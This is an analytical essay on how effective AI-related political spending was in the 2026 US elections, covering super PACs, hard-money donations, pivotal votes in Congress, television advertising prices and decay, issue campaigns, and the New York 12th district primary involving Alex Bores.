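Late spending raised the share somewhat. The AI groups' spending that White lists in contested November races adds up to a little over $7 million, including spending by smaller groups and money that helped Graham in her primary runoff. That is about 9 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle. White's election guide puts the share of spending in competitive races much higher, at 72 percent, but it includes close primaries and the crypto industry's super PACs, which spent twice as much as the AI groups.

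Fear of public hostility is one possible reason for the low share. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how far the public had turned against AI. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. A rival super PAC that favors regulation paid for the poll, so its result deserves a slight discount. Leading the Future, which had money to spare, spent most of its general election budget in safe seats, where its support was very unlikely to make a candidate lose.

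A shortage of useful races would produce the same pattern, and the crypto industry's experience suggests that AI donors faced one. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC network, spent $58.6 million on three Republicans who lost competitive general elections. Most of that went to the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown had a long record of opposing the industry. So a single-issue group will spend heavily in a general election when one candidate stands out on its issue. The AI networks had nobody comparable to Brown in a close Senate race, but in the House they had Rutinel, and Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent.

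Public First's behavior is harder to interpret. It spent nothing on the general election until late October, even though it campaigns for rules that most voters say they want. It may have seen few useful races, but it also had less money it could legally or contractually spend on candidates, since Anthropic's gifts excluded elections.

Hostility probably explains more of Leading the Future's caution, because the network had plenty of cash and an obvious interest in who won. But even a popular AI group would have found few general elections where the candidates differed much on AI. Recruiting better candidates could ease that shortage by 2028 or 2030, but a larger budget may make the hostility worse.

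The crypto results also suggest that heavy spending is not necessarily useful spending. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown won despite $64 million of crypto money. The industry's money may still have bought goodwill in the safe seats, which is a reason to give even when the money is unlikely to change the result. The Intercept quotes Sledge suggesting that the AI networks have the same motive, since a few friends in Congress can be enough to stop a bill.

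### Hard money depends on the number of donors

Direct gifts to candidates avoid some of these problems. The campaign controls the money, can spend it on staff and events as well as advertising, and doesn't have to worry about an outside group's mistakes. Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded first and super PAC help second (*AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*).

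But the cap of $7,000 per donor and candidate keeps the totals small unless many people give to many candidates.

| Donors giving the maximum | To 1 candidate | To 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $490,000 | $4.9 million |
| 500 | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| 2,000 | $14 million | $140 million |

The first row is close to the number of Anthropic employees who had given by the end of March 2026. Transformer found that they had given more than $880,000 in 302 donations, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors in a company of more than 2,500 people. The three largest donors gave about a third of the total, and half of the donors gave $6,500 or less. Bores received $186,000 of the money and Wiener more than $110,000. OpenAI's employees had given a little over $300,000.

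New wealth will help here mainly by adding donors. Reaching the bottom right of the table would take 2,000 people who are each willing to give $70,000 across ten campaigns and be named in public records. It would also take ten candidates who could each use $14 million. That is almost twice what the median House incumbent in a toss-up race raised in 2023 and 2024, so many campaigns would run out of good uses for the money before reaching that amount.

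One team that advises AI safety donors considers roughly the first $50,000 a person gives each year substantially more valuable than the rest. That money can go to about seven campaigns that need many donors, at $7,000 per campaign. Beyond that, a donor is mostly funding things that one rich person could fund alone.

The same team publishes its funding bars. It will recommend a direct political donation if, at the rate the donation does good, improving the long-run future by 1 percent would cost no more than about $700 million. For gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, the limit is about $3 billion. Political donations therefore have to do more than four times as much good per dollar, probably because so much of the available money is in charitable accounts that can't fund campaigns. These figures rest on judgments about the far future that nobody can check, but a donor who uses the stricter bar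 will find that politics can usefully absorb less money.

For most candidates, the team sets a fundraising target and stops recommending gifts once donors have met it. Sometimes it collects pledges first and then asks only as many donors as it needs to give, which saves the other donors' money for later candidates. It makes an exception for a few campaigns so good that it expects to run out of donors before additional gifts stop being worth recommending.

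A small donor complained that after the public appeals for Bores and Wiener, nobody announced publicly that either candidate had enough money. Someone connected with the fundraising had also asked this donor to press a friend for more money on a launch day, despite knowing that another gift would by then do much less good. The team replied that most of its targets apply to quieter appeals to a small set of donors, which outsiders rarely see. If so, most of the candidates the team supports already receive as much hard money as they can usefully absorb, and a shortage of donors limits only the best few.

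### The few votes that decide a bill

Winning an election helps only if the new member changes what Congress does. *Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel, 1998) explains why a few members usually decide whether a bill passes. If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of AI regulation, a bill that tightens the rules gathers votes from the top of the ranking down. A simple majority can pass it, but opponents can filibuster until 60 senators vote to end debate, so its sponsors have to satisfy the 60th senator. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override, so the sponsors need the 67th senator and, in a similar ranking of the House, the 290th member.

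Krehbiel called these members pivots. Replacing a strong supporter with an even stronger one, or one firm opponent with another, doesn't change the pivot. To pass a bill, sponsors must write it to suit the pivot, however many strong supporters they have.

A bill that loosens the rules, such as one that overrides state AI laws, draws its support first from the senators who least favor regulation. It also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. A donor who wants to protect existing state laws therefore needs 19 fewer allies there than one who wants a new federal law.

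The 2026 elections left Republicans with the deciding votes. If the remaining races went as forecast, Democrats and their allies will have 54 or 55 senators in January 2027. A safety bill that all of them support would need the votes of five or six Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 12 or 13 Republican senators and as many as 32 House Republicans.

A donor can estimate the value of one more supporter in Congress using the same bell curve that gives the chance of deciding an election. Suppose 54 senators are likely to support a bill, with a standard deviation of 4. One more supporter changes the result only if exactly 59 others vote yes, which has about a 5 percent chance of happening. If the House has 240 likely supporters, with a standard deviation of 20, one more vote has about a 1 percent chance of completing a majority.

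At these odds, changing one House vote through an election looks very expensive. If the candidate would vote for this bill and the opponent against it, raising the candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point would raise the bill's chance of passing by about 1 in 10,000. At the earlier estimate of $105,000 per point, that works out to about $1 billion per expected passage. If both would vote for it, the money wouldn't affect the bill through their votes. The supporter's judgment that electing Bores would cut existential risk by 1 in 5,000 is therefore plausible only if he would do much more in Congress than vote.

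Krehbiel's model leaves out the members who decide whether a vote takes place. Committee chairs choose which bills get a hearing, and party leaders choose which reach the floor. Other political scientists argue that majority leaders often hold back bills that would pass but would split their own party. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but this rarely works. Donors have little influence over who becomes a chair or leader, because the parties fill these posts and senior members often come from safe seats. White reported that the crypto industry spent $1.9 million trying to keep Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, in office, but he lost.

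One well-placed member can still matter a great deal. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer, and then rejected the deal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Electing one more Democrat would have made little difference, because Democrats already opposed the ban and Republicans had the majority.

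An expert champion can have this kind of influence more often. Most members know little about AI and have no time to learn, so a colleague who understands it can write the bill, find the compromise that wins the pivotal vote and tell others which amendments would make the bill ineffective. Wiener did much of this in California. After the governor vetoed his first AI safety bill, SB 1047, he returned the next year with a narrower one, SB 53, which became law. Many legislators would have dropped the subject after making powerful enemies in the technology industry.

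A champion's influence is also limited, because new House members have no seniority and few hold leadership positions. Several champions would write many of the same bills and brief the same colleagues, so a fifth would probably add much less than the first. Electing champions is therefore a good use of the first few million dollars but a poor way to spend hundreds of millions.

### State legislatures and governors

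States offer many more openings, with over 7,000 legislators and 50 governors. State bills usually need only a simple majority and the governor's signature, so the governor often decides. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both houses passed it. But only a few governor's races are close at any one time. Coleman and Kondik (2026), in *Four Rating Changes, Headlined by Alaska Senate Moving to Leans Democratic*, counted three toss-ups in early October. As in congressional races, the industry has also backed a candidate during primary season, without waiting for a close general election. By June, Leading the Future had funded a committee supporting Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

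Some of the limits on spending in federal races are weaker in state races. Texas and Virginia, for example, don't cap what one person may give to a candidate for governor or the legislature, so a few rich donors can give as much as thousands of donors could in a federal race. Each vote may also cost less to win, since television advertising has its largest effects in contests that voters know little about.

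Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, has set aside far more money for state politics than it has spent. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed $45 million in one Meta committee and $20 million in another for California, both dormant in June 2026, five months before the election. Meta's political spending had reached only $1.9 million, and its active committees were working on races in Texas and Illinois. The company may have been saving the rest for the autumn or for later years, rather than lacking ways to spend it.

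Few states matter as much as California or New York, whose laws reach nearly every large AI developer because the developers do business there. Passing similar laws in twenty smaller states might add little to the protection those two already provide. Congress could also override all of these laws, so the return on state spending depends partly on whether 41 senators will keep blocking such a bill.

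## Advertising prices, crowding and issue campaigns

A super PAC that enters a race will spend most of its money on advertising and will usually pay more for airtime than the candidate it supports. Television stations have a limited number of advertising slots each hour, and few of them are next to the local news and other programs that many voters watch. From September of an election year, candidates, parties, super PACs and businesses compete for the same slots, which raises prices.

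The federal Communications Act, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *Supreme Court Decision Renews Focus on Political Advertising and Lowest Unit Charge*, protects candidates from part of that rise. For 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than the lowest price it charges any advertiser for the same class and amount of time in the same period. "Class" covers terms such as whether the station may drop the advertisement if somebody else offers more. Super PACs have no such right, so stations can charge them whatever they will pay.

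In March 2026, the FCC (2026), the federal broadcasting regulator, told stations that the discount also covered advertisements that parties coordinate with their candidates. A federal appeals court overturned that notice in late August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two Democratic media buyers and the top lawyers for the Republican campaign committees then sent stations opposing legal threats. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in September, where Campaign Legal Center (2026) argued that the notice, together with recent FEC rulings, extended the discount to super PACs as well. If the courts accept this extension, super PACs will get considerably more airtime for their money.

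### How many fewer ads a super PAC gets

*Price discrimination in political advertising* (Moshary, 2020) found that political action committees paid 32 percent more than the regulated rate for campaigns in the 2012 presidential election. At that premium, a dollar buys 24 percent fewer advertisements. Television markets often cross state lines, so some viewers can't vote in the state an advertisement targets. Moshary used this mismatch to estimate what the committees were willing to pay, and found that stations charged them more for the kinds of viewers they most wanted.

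The premium could be much larger in a contested market. In the last days of the 2012 campaign, a thirty-second spot in Las Vegas typically cost $946, but candidates paid $364 less, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Las Vegas* (2012). A million dollars bought about 1,720 spots at the candidates' price and 1,060 at full price. TVNewsCheck's *Super PACs Pay Up To 4x More For TV Spots* compared prices for the same programs that year and found the widest gaps in primetime.

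*Why the GOP's spending advantage is nowhere near as big as it looks* (Nir, 2026) reports that super PACs in the 2026 Texas Senate race were paying more than twice the candidates' rate for ads by the second week of September. In 2024 the ratio reached three to one by election day. An unnamed Democrat told CNN in late September 2026 that it was already as high as five to one in Texas, though Democrats had an interest in making Republican spending look wasteful.

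This can be checked against figures for both sides' spending and audiences, which *GOP's war for eyeballs* (Nichols and Kight, 2026) reported for three Senate races in the first weeks of September. A view is one estimated showing of an advertisement to one person, and the last two columns show spending per view.

| Race | Republican side | Democratic side | Republican cost per 1,000 views | Democratic cost per 1,000 views |
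|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $37 million, 502 million views | $9.5 million, 331 million views | $74 | $29 |
| Ohio | $22 million, 406 million views | $14 million, 320 million views | $54 | $44 |
| North Carolina | $10.6 million, 226 million views | $9 million, 245 million views | $47 | $37 |

In Texas, $1 million bought about 35 million views at the Democrats' average price and 14 million at the Republicans', or 61 percent fewer. Republicans relied heavily on super PACs, while much of the Democratic money came from their candidate James Talarico's campaign. Since each party's total can include both kinds of buyer, the price gap between super PACs and candidates was probably wider than the table shows.

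Texas was unusual. Across nine competitive Senate races in September, Republicans spent $233 million on broadcast television and Democrats spent $121 million, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Are Spending More to Get Less* (2026). Republicans got only about 40 percent more rating points, a measure of audience, so they paid about 38 percent more per point, which is close to Moshary's figure. A premium of about a third seems normal, and the multiples of two to five appear where outside groups spend heavily late in a race. In Texas, Republican groups spent $131 million in 17 days, according to Kight's *The staggering cost of winning a Senate seat in 2026* (2026).

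Cox's ratios compare the effects of dollars, so they already include the higher price super PACs pay for airtime. A donor who discounts super PAC money by these ratios and then subtracts the premium would count it twice. A premium of a third would explain only part of Cox's finding that super PAC spending is a third as effective as candidate spending in general elections.

The premium may matter less as advertising moves online. Broadcast and cable television took about 61 percent of political advertising money through October 28, 2026, down from nearly 72 percent in the 2022 cycle, according to Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026). Campaign spending on streaming more than doubled and overtook spending on cable. The candidates' discount doesn't apply to streaming services, so a super PAC is probably at less of a disadvantage there.

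### A record market, concentrated in a few states

Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2026 cycle, according to data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported in *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (Political Wire, 2026). That was 8 percent more than in 2024, a presidential year, and about three times the 2018 midterm total, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). Senate races took nearly $3.4 billion, governors' races $2.6 billion, House races more than $2.4 billion and lower offices about $3 billion.

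Sellers easily absorbed the roughly $900 million that the market gained between 2024 and 2026, although some of that growth probably came from higher prices rather than more advertisements.

Seven states made up nearly half of the total. California passed $1.3 billion and Texas $1.1 billion, with the Texas Senate race alone accounting for $600 million. A buyer can't move unused airtime from a quiet state to a crowded one, so shortages are local. Alaska's Senate race was on course for $76 million in advertising, which Kight said was enough to fill most of the state's inventory. In Maine, the two sides' planned spending came to $167 per voting-age resident.

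In House primaries, where an AI donor's money may do the most good, broadcast television advertisements can reach mostly people who live outside the district. The New York market has about 20 million people and a House district has fewer than 800,000, so at least 95 percent of the people who see a broadcast advertisement for a candidate in one district live somewhere else. Mail, streaming and canvassing can target the right households, but they cost more for each person reached. Broadcast time is a much better buy in a district that fills most of a small television market.

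### Why each further ad is worth less

Suppose that every adult in a state is equally likely to see each showing of an advertisement. Once a campaign has bought an average of m views per adult, the share of adults who have never seen it is

Share not yet reached = e^(−m)

At an average of one view per adult, 37 percent of adults haven't seen the advertisement. At three views the figure is 5 percent, and at five it is below 1 percent, so nearly all further views go to people who have already seen it. A second or third viewing can still help, since people forget or weren't paying attention, but by then most of the people it could persuade have had several chances to see it. Because some people watch far more television than others, a real campaign keeps reaching a few new viewers for longer than the formula implies, while showing the advertisement dozens of times to the heaviest viewers.

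The other side's advertising lowers the value of a view too. Suppose one side buys A views, its opponents buy B, and voters respond to the first side's share of the total, A ÷ (A + B). One more view then raises that share by B ÷ (A + B)². If both sides double their advertising, each additional view has half the effect. In Texas, the two sides together bought 833 million views in 17 days, or about two a day for every adult in the state.

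The evidence that crowding matters this much is mixed. Nir noted in early October that Talarico's three-point poll lead had not changed since the Republican advertising began, but Talarico might have gained ground without it. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns in most races, and put the cost of a vote in a Senate race at about $200.

That price can't hold in a place like Maine. If the two parties split the spending evenly, each spent about $84 per adult. At $200 a vote, each party's advertising would have won 42 votes for every 100 adults, including the many who don't vote at all. Even at twice that price, it would have won 21, which is still hard to believe. Crowding probably matters little in ordinary races but a great deal in the few most contested ones, which are also the easiest places to spend $50 million.

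### How fast the effect fades

A donor could avoid the high prices and the crowding by advertising months before the election. Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let researchers test whether this works (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). The researchers randomly assigned when about $2 million of advertising would start in different parts of the state, and how much television advertising each part would get. In 18 media markets, the television campaign began in a randomly chosen week of January, two months before the primary. Interviewers telephoned voters in every market each day and asked whom they would support, without mentioning the advertisements.

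*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in weeks when the advertisements ran, and by about 6 points at the heaviest volume. A week later the average effect was about zero (−0.17 points). Radio had no significant effect at any time. The heaviest volume cost about $3 million a week statewide, which J-PAL calculated as less than $5 per voter persuaded, but almost none of those voters would have stayed persuaded until the primary.

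Because the effect fades so quickly, early advertising is poor value even when it is cheap. If the effect halved each week, which is slower than it faded in Texas, an advertisement shown five weeks before the vote would have only 1/32 of its effect left on election day. A campaign would get more remaining effect per dollar by showing it two and a half weeks later, even at five times the price.

A donor can, however, reserve advertising time early and use it late. Groups that book ahead get lower prices and can often cancel if the race changes. The crypto network Fairshake had reserved $30 million of advertising in Ohio by September. In North Carolina, a Republican super PAC canceled $6.5 million of October advertising when its candidate fell behind. Waiting to see which races are close also has value, but buyers who wait pay higher prices.

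The Texas result may overstate how much the effects of advertising fade for an unknown candidate. Perry was a sitting governor, and his main advertisement set images of landscapes and schools to a speech about pride in Texas. A viewer who learns from an advertisement that a candidate exists, or wrote a particular law, may remember that longer than a pleasant feeling about a familiar politician. The experiment also provides no evidence about the endorsements that early donations can attract.

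### Advertising and films outside election season

Kim's proposal for mass media is less tied to elections. In her essay, first published on The Counterfactual, she cited 73 percent support among Americans for AI safety mandates. But only 24 percent of voters in the Yale poll treated AI as a priority, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living and 75 percent for healthcare. She wanted to close that gap with a professional media operation, national advertising and films.

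She would reach parents through the harm that chatbots do to children, workers through job losses, and environmentalists through the gas turbines that power data centers, so her plan doesn't require the public to worry about superintelligence. These groups are already organized, and she thought they mainly lacked money and a way to work together.

By the autumn, candidates were using one of these complaints, the one about data centers. Greenwood reports AdImpact's finding that Democrats ran fewer advertisements about housing and immigration enforcement after the primaries, and more about data centers and corruption. Campaigns test their messages, so this suggests that data centers had begun to matter to voters. Kim's coalition faces a difficulty, however, because many people object to data centers over electricity bills, water or noise, and a legislator can satisfy them with a law on utility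 rates that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

AI safety groups would face no practical obstacle to buying the advertising. At the $29 per thousand views that Democrats paid in Texas in September, $1 billion would buy two or three views a week for every American adult for a year. A campaign of that size would stand out, since all political advertising in 2025 came to $1.86 billion, a record for a year without federal elections. Even $100 million would put AI among the most advertised issues. When spending for the 2026 cycle first passed $1 billion, advertisers had spent about $104 million on healthcare and about $75 million on immigration, according to Barrett Media's *Political Advertising For 2026 Election Cycle Already Past $1 Billion*. The Department of Homeland Security alone had spent $74 million.

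It is much less clear that such a campaign would change what people think. In *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021), Kalla and Broockman reported the first field experiment on interest groups' television advertisements. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. The voters answered a seemingly unrelated survey either while the advertisements were running or one or three days after they stopped. Voters remembered seeing the advertisements, but three of the four barely changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day.

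AI could be an easier subject than immigration. Advertising works best on people who know least, and many voters have thought little about AI, while most had firm views on immigration long before the experiment. The voters also remembered a fact from one of the advertisements, so a campaign might teach people something that lasts even if it doesn't persuade them. And Kim mainly wants people who already agree with her to care more, whereas the experiment measured which side voters took. The immigration result is therefore not strong evidence that AI advertising would fail, though these differences don't show that it works.

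If the effects do fade within days, a donor has to keep paying to maintain them, and a year-round campaign wastes most of its budget on weeks when no legislator is deciding anything. It would make more sense to advertise just before an important vote, in the home states of the few senators who might change sides. The heaviest volume in Texas cost $3 million a week in 2006. If prices have doubled since then, four weeks would cost $24 million in a state that large, and the same campaign in the states of six senators would cost at most about $144 million. Few states are close to the size of Texas, so the real figure would probably be well under $100 million. The senators might still ignore the campaign, but a larger budget could do little more to reach their voters in the time available.

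Films last longer than advertisements, and a few seem to have influenced policy. Kim's best example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. She said President Reagan credited it with shifting his thinking on disarmament. She also pointed to *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media that reached 100 million households on Netflix, but that figure measures its audience, not its effect on the law. The Reagan example depends on one powerful viewer's reaction, which nobody can plan for.

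The film closest to what Kim proposes, *The AI Doc*, did badly at the American box office. Kim called it the field's biggest media project so far, and it had an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews. But it took only $713,480, which is about 64,000 tickets, or one for every 4,000 adults. It opened in 786 theaters, and by the fourth day they averaged $86 each, or about eight tickets.

Kim blamed distribution for the film's failure. Netflix had put *The Social Dilemma* on every subscriber's home screen, and she wanted donors to fund films designed for streaming from the start. Streaming would probably bring a larger audience than a release in theaters, and one failure is weak evidence about how the next film would do. But streaming services choose what to put on their home screens for their own reasons, so donors can pay for a film and its marketing without securing that placement.

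The comparison with *Barbie* is also of limited use, because a studio pays for such a film expecting to earn the money back from audiences. Investors would fund an AI film with the same prospects, so donors are needed only for films that investors turn down, which will usually have smaller audiences. Since success is hard to predict, ten documentaries at $5 million each seem a better use of money than one film at $250 million, if the field can find ten good filmmakers who want to make them.

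Donors could learn a lot before committing large sums. A commenter on Kim's essay suggested that she ask for $1 million to run trials and focus groups, then return in six months with a plan for spending $100 million. In a useful trial, researchers would show AI advertisements to randomly chosen voters and ask them a month later how they rank AI among other issues. They could also count how many of those voters contacted Congress, which is closer to what Kim wants than any poll answer.

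## How rivals and candidates react to large sums

When a donor spends, opponents raise money in reply, and candidates may refuse an industry's help or campaign against it. Most of the arithmetic so far leaves out these reactions. The best record of them comes from the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores ran and the AI networks spent more than in any other race.

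### Who paid for what in New York

The district covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Eight Democrats ran to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. One of them, Micah Lasher, was a state legislator who had co-sponsored Bores's RAISE Act and had worked for Nadler and for former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher won on June 23 with about 39 percent of the vote to 34 percent for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

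Six super PACs account for nearly all the outside money. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) lists their targets and funders.

| Super PAC | Main source of money | Aim | Spending | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For Bores | $13.2 million | $21.3 million |
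| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | For Bores | $3.5 million | $24.8 million |
| DREAM NYC | An Anthropic employee and others | For Bores | $1.8 million | $26.6 million |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million | $36.6 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Latino political groups | Against Lasher | $3 million | $39.6 million |

The published totals seem to conflict because they include different groups. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two AI networks alone. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, which matches the total when Larsen's group and DREAM NYC are included. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) counted more than $39 million from all outside groups. The $13.2 million for Public First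 is Sledge's total minus the $8.1 million that Stan reports for Leading the Future.

Even with this division, it is not entirely clear who was fighting over AI. Nuestro PAC supports Latino interests, but no leading candidate was Latino. City & State suspected a link to the AI fight, because one of the PAC's donors had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

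Most of the money for Bores came late. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for him and $4.2 million against him, so about $13 million of his support arrived in the last three weeks. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how Leading the Future set out to crush Bores and another part of Silicon Valley then came to his rescue. Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, said he was disgusted by the attacks and wanted to be a counterweight.

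### What the result does to the linear model

A five-point gap is 4,500 votes if 90,000 people voted, as the launch-day model assumed, or 6,000 if 120,000 did. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, said Bores came within a few thousand votes of the seat. At the model's $300 per net vote, closing the gap would have cost between $1.35 million and $1.8 million. Bores's supporters spent $18.5 million, at least ten times as much. At the same rate, that would have bought about 62,000 net votes, more than two-thirds of the turnout the model assumed.

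This apparent refutation of the linear model leaves out the other side's money. If attacks on Lasher count as help for Bores, groups spent $21.5 million helping Bores and $18.1 million helping Lasher. At $300 per net vote, the $3.4 million difference would buy about 11,300 net votes, or 12.6 percentage points. The model had Bores ten points behind Lasher on launch day, so he should have won by about three.

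The table compares this forecast with others. The rows with diminishing returns use the illustrative curve from earlier, in which the first vote costs $300 and the price has doubled once spending reaches $1 million.

| Assumption about outside money | Forecast margin for Bores |
|---|---|
| It had no effect | −10 points |
| Every $300 bought a net vote, on both sides | +3 points |
| Returns diminished on both sides | −9 points |
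| Returns diminished, and the attacks on Bores did nothing | −7 points |
| Returns diminished, and the attacks helped Bores as much as ads for him | −6 points |
| Actual result | −5 points |

The linear model was eight points too high and the diminishing-returns curve was four points too low, but both errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. In the launch-day simulation, Bores had a 1.45 percent chance of losing by less than a point, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points if the margin follows a bell curve centered on −10. With that much uncertainty, it would take about 17 similar races to distinguish the two models with reasonable confidence.

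### Three explanations for the loss

The simplest explanation is diminishing returns. By June, voters in the district had received months of mail and advertising, so another $13 million over three weeks probably reached few people who hadn't already heard of Bores. Money also did little for George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of President Trump. He had raised $6.6 million by June 3, more than anyone else in the race, but did not finish in the top three.

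Another possibility is that the money helped Bores but his opponents countered its effect. Bores led Lasher by an average of 1.5 points in four May polls. He then lost by five points, even though most of his outside support arrived after those polls. Bloomberg's advertising, the attacks on Bores and Lasher's endorsements from Nadler and the governor could each have offset some of that support.

Calvin gave a third account, that the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him almost to victory. Bores did use the attacks in his campaign, and they brought him national attention. But Lasher, whom the AI industry didn't attack, gained almost as much. In one firm's polls, Bores rose from 11 percent around the beginning of March to 26 percent in mid-May, while Lasher rose from 11 to 23 percent.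 Both probably gained mainly because voters had started to pay attention.

A backlash could also have happened alongside the other two effects. It would help explain why $8.1 million in attacks didn't end Bores's chances, but not why he lost with $18.5 million in support. We can't separate the explanations because we don't know how he would have done without the attacks, or with only the first $5 million of support.

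### A simple model of cancelling

Economists often describe contests of this kind with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side's chance of winning is

Chance of winning = x ÷ (x + y)

If a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, x ÷ (x + y), then the chance stays the same when both sides double their spending, because 2x ÷ (2x + 2y) is the same number. Raising that chance by a given amount, however, now costs twice as much.

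| Spending by each side | First side's chance | Gain if it alone adds $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50% | 4.5 points |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 points |
| $20 million | 50% | 1.2 points |

The formula also shows how a smaller spender can resist a larger one. To keep its chance of winning the same, the first side has to spend x ÷ y dollars for each dollar the other side adds. A network that spends $20 million against $2 million therefore needs $10 to offset each further dollar from its opponents.

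Leicht thought opponents in the New York race had canceled a large effort at a fraction of its cost. His description fits if only the AI networks are counted, since Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Public First's $13.2 million and Bores, its target, lost. But Bloomberg's $10 million made the two sides' spending nearly equal. When all the outside money is included, the formula implies that one more dollar spent against Bores would have offset only about $1.20 spent for him.

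Leicht's argument depends more on the attention that large spending attracts than on this arithmetic. Opponents can raise money just by pointing to a conspicuous spender, and he thought the publicity had already led some candidates to refuse to engage with AI policy at all. Neither effect requires opponents to spend much.

In late 2025, Daniel Eth used similar reasoning in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* to predict that Public First could hold off a richer opponent. He argued that a network spends its first dollars on the best races and on making unknown candidates known, so the smaller network would get more from each dollar. He also expected public opinion to help, because politicians who can find large donors on either side of an issue may as well side with the voters. In New York, though, Public First spent more than Leading the Future, so Leading the Future had the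 advantage of being smaller.

Cancelling isn't automatic, because the opponents have to think the race is worth the money. Suppose they value winning at V and choose their spending to get the most value after costs. In the contest model their best reply is

y = √(x × V) − x

If V is $40 million, rivals spend $7.5 million in response to a donor's $2.5 million, and $10 million in response to $10 million. They spend only $8.3 million in response to $20 million, and nothing in response to $40 million. In theory, a donor can therefore succeed by greatly outspending an opponent, but the first $10 million leads the opponent to spend more.

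Leading the Future's behavior is consistent with this pattern. After early June it added about $4 million against Bores while his supporters added $13 million, and it kept tens of millions in reserve. But it may have thought that Lasher would win anyway. Opponents can also value a race more when a donor treats it as a test of strength, since losing then damages their reputation as well as losing them a seat.

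The networks grew out of this kind of reaction. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that investors had created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's work on AI laws. Public First then formed to counter Leading the Future. A billion dollars for AI safety politics would probably attract new opposing money too, although the industry has so much at stake that it might spend heavily anyway.

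### Carrick Flynn's campaign in 2022

A large sum can fail even without opposition on this scale. In a 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon, Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent $11 million on Carrick Flynn. People in the effective altruism movement gave his campaign an estimated $900,000. Flynn won about 19 percent of the vote to Andrea Salinas's 38 percent, according to *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (Stein-Perlman, 2022).

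Salinas won with much less spending per vote. The contest model would have made Flynn a strong favorite because it includes only money, not differences between the candidates. Salinas was a state legislator, while Flynn had never held office.

On the night of Flynn's primary, Stein-Perlman guessed that one more dollar would have raised the chance of winning such a race by about 1 in 500 million. That comes to $5 million per percentage point, nearly 50 times the estimate for early gifts to Bores. He thought Flynn would have lost even with $100 million, but he still considered the donations reasonable when people made them.

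Others in the discussion blamed the kind of money rather than the amount. By the end of April, Flynn's own campaign had raised just under $1 million to Salinas's $600,000, and two losing candidates had raised or lent themselves more than he had. So his advantage was much smaller in hard money than in super PAC spending. The super PAC may also have made the hard money less useful. One donor, Aaron Gertler, wrote that he might not have given if he had known the super PAC would spend millions.

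### War chests that work without being spent

A very large budget could still be worth having if fear of it changes how legislators act. If a hundred members of Congress fear a reserve, it may affect more votes in Congress than any single campaign, even with no spending in most of their districts. If this works, cost per net vote is the wrong measure of the budget's value.

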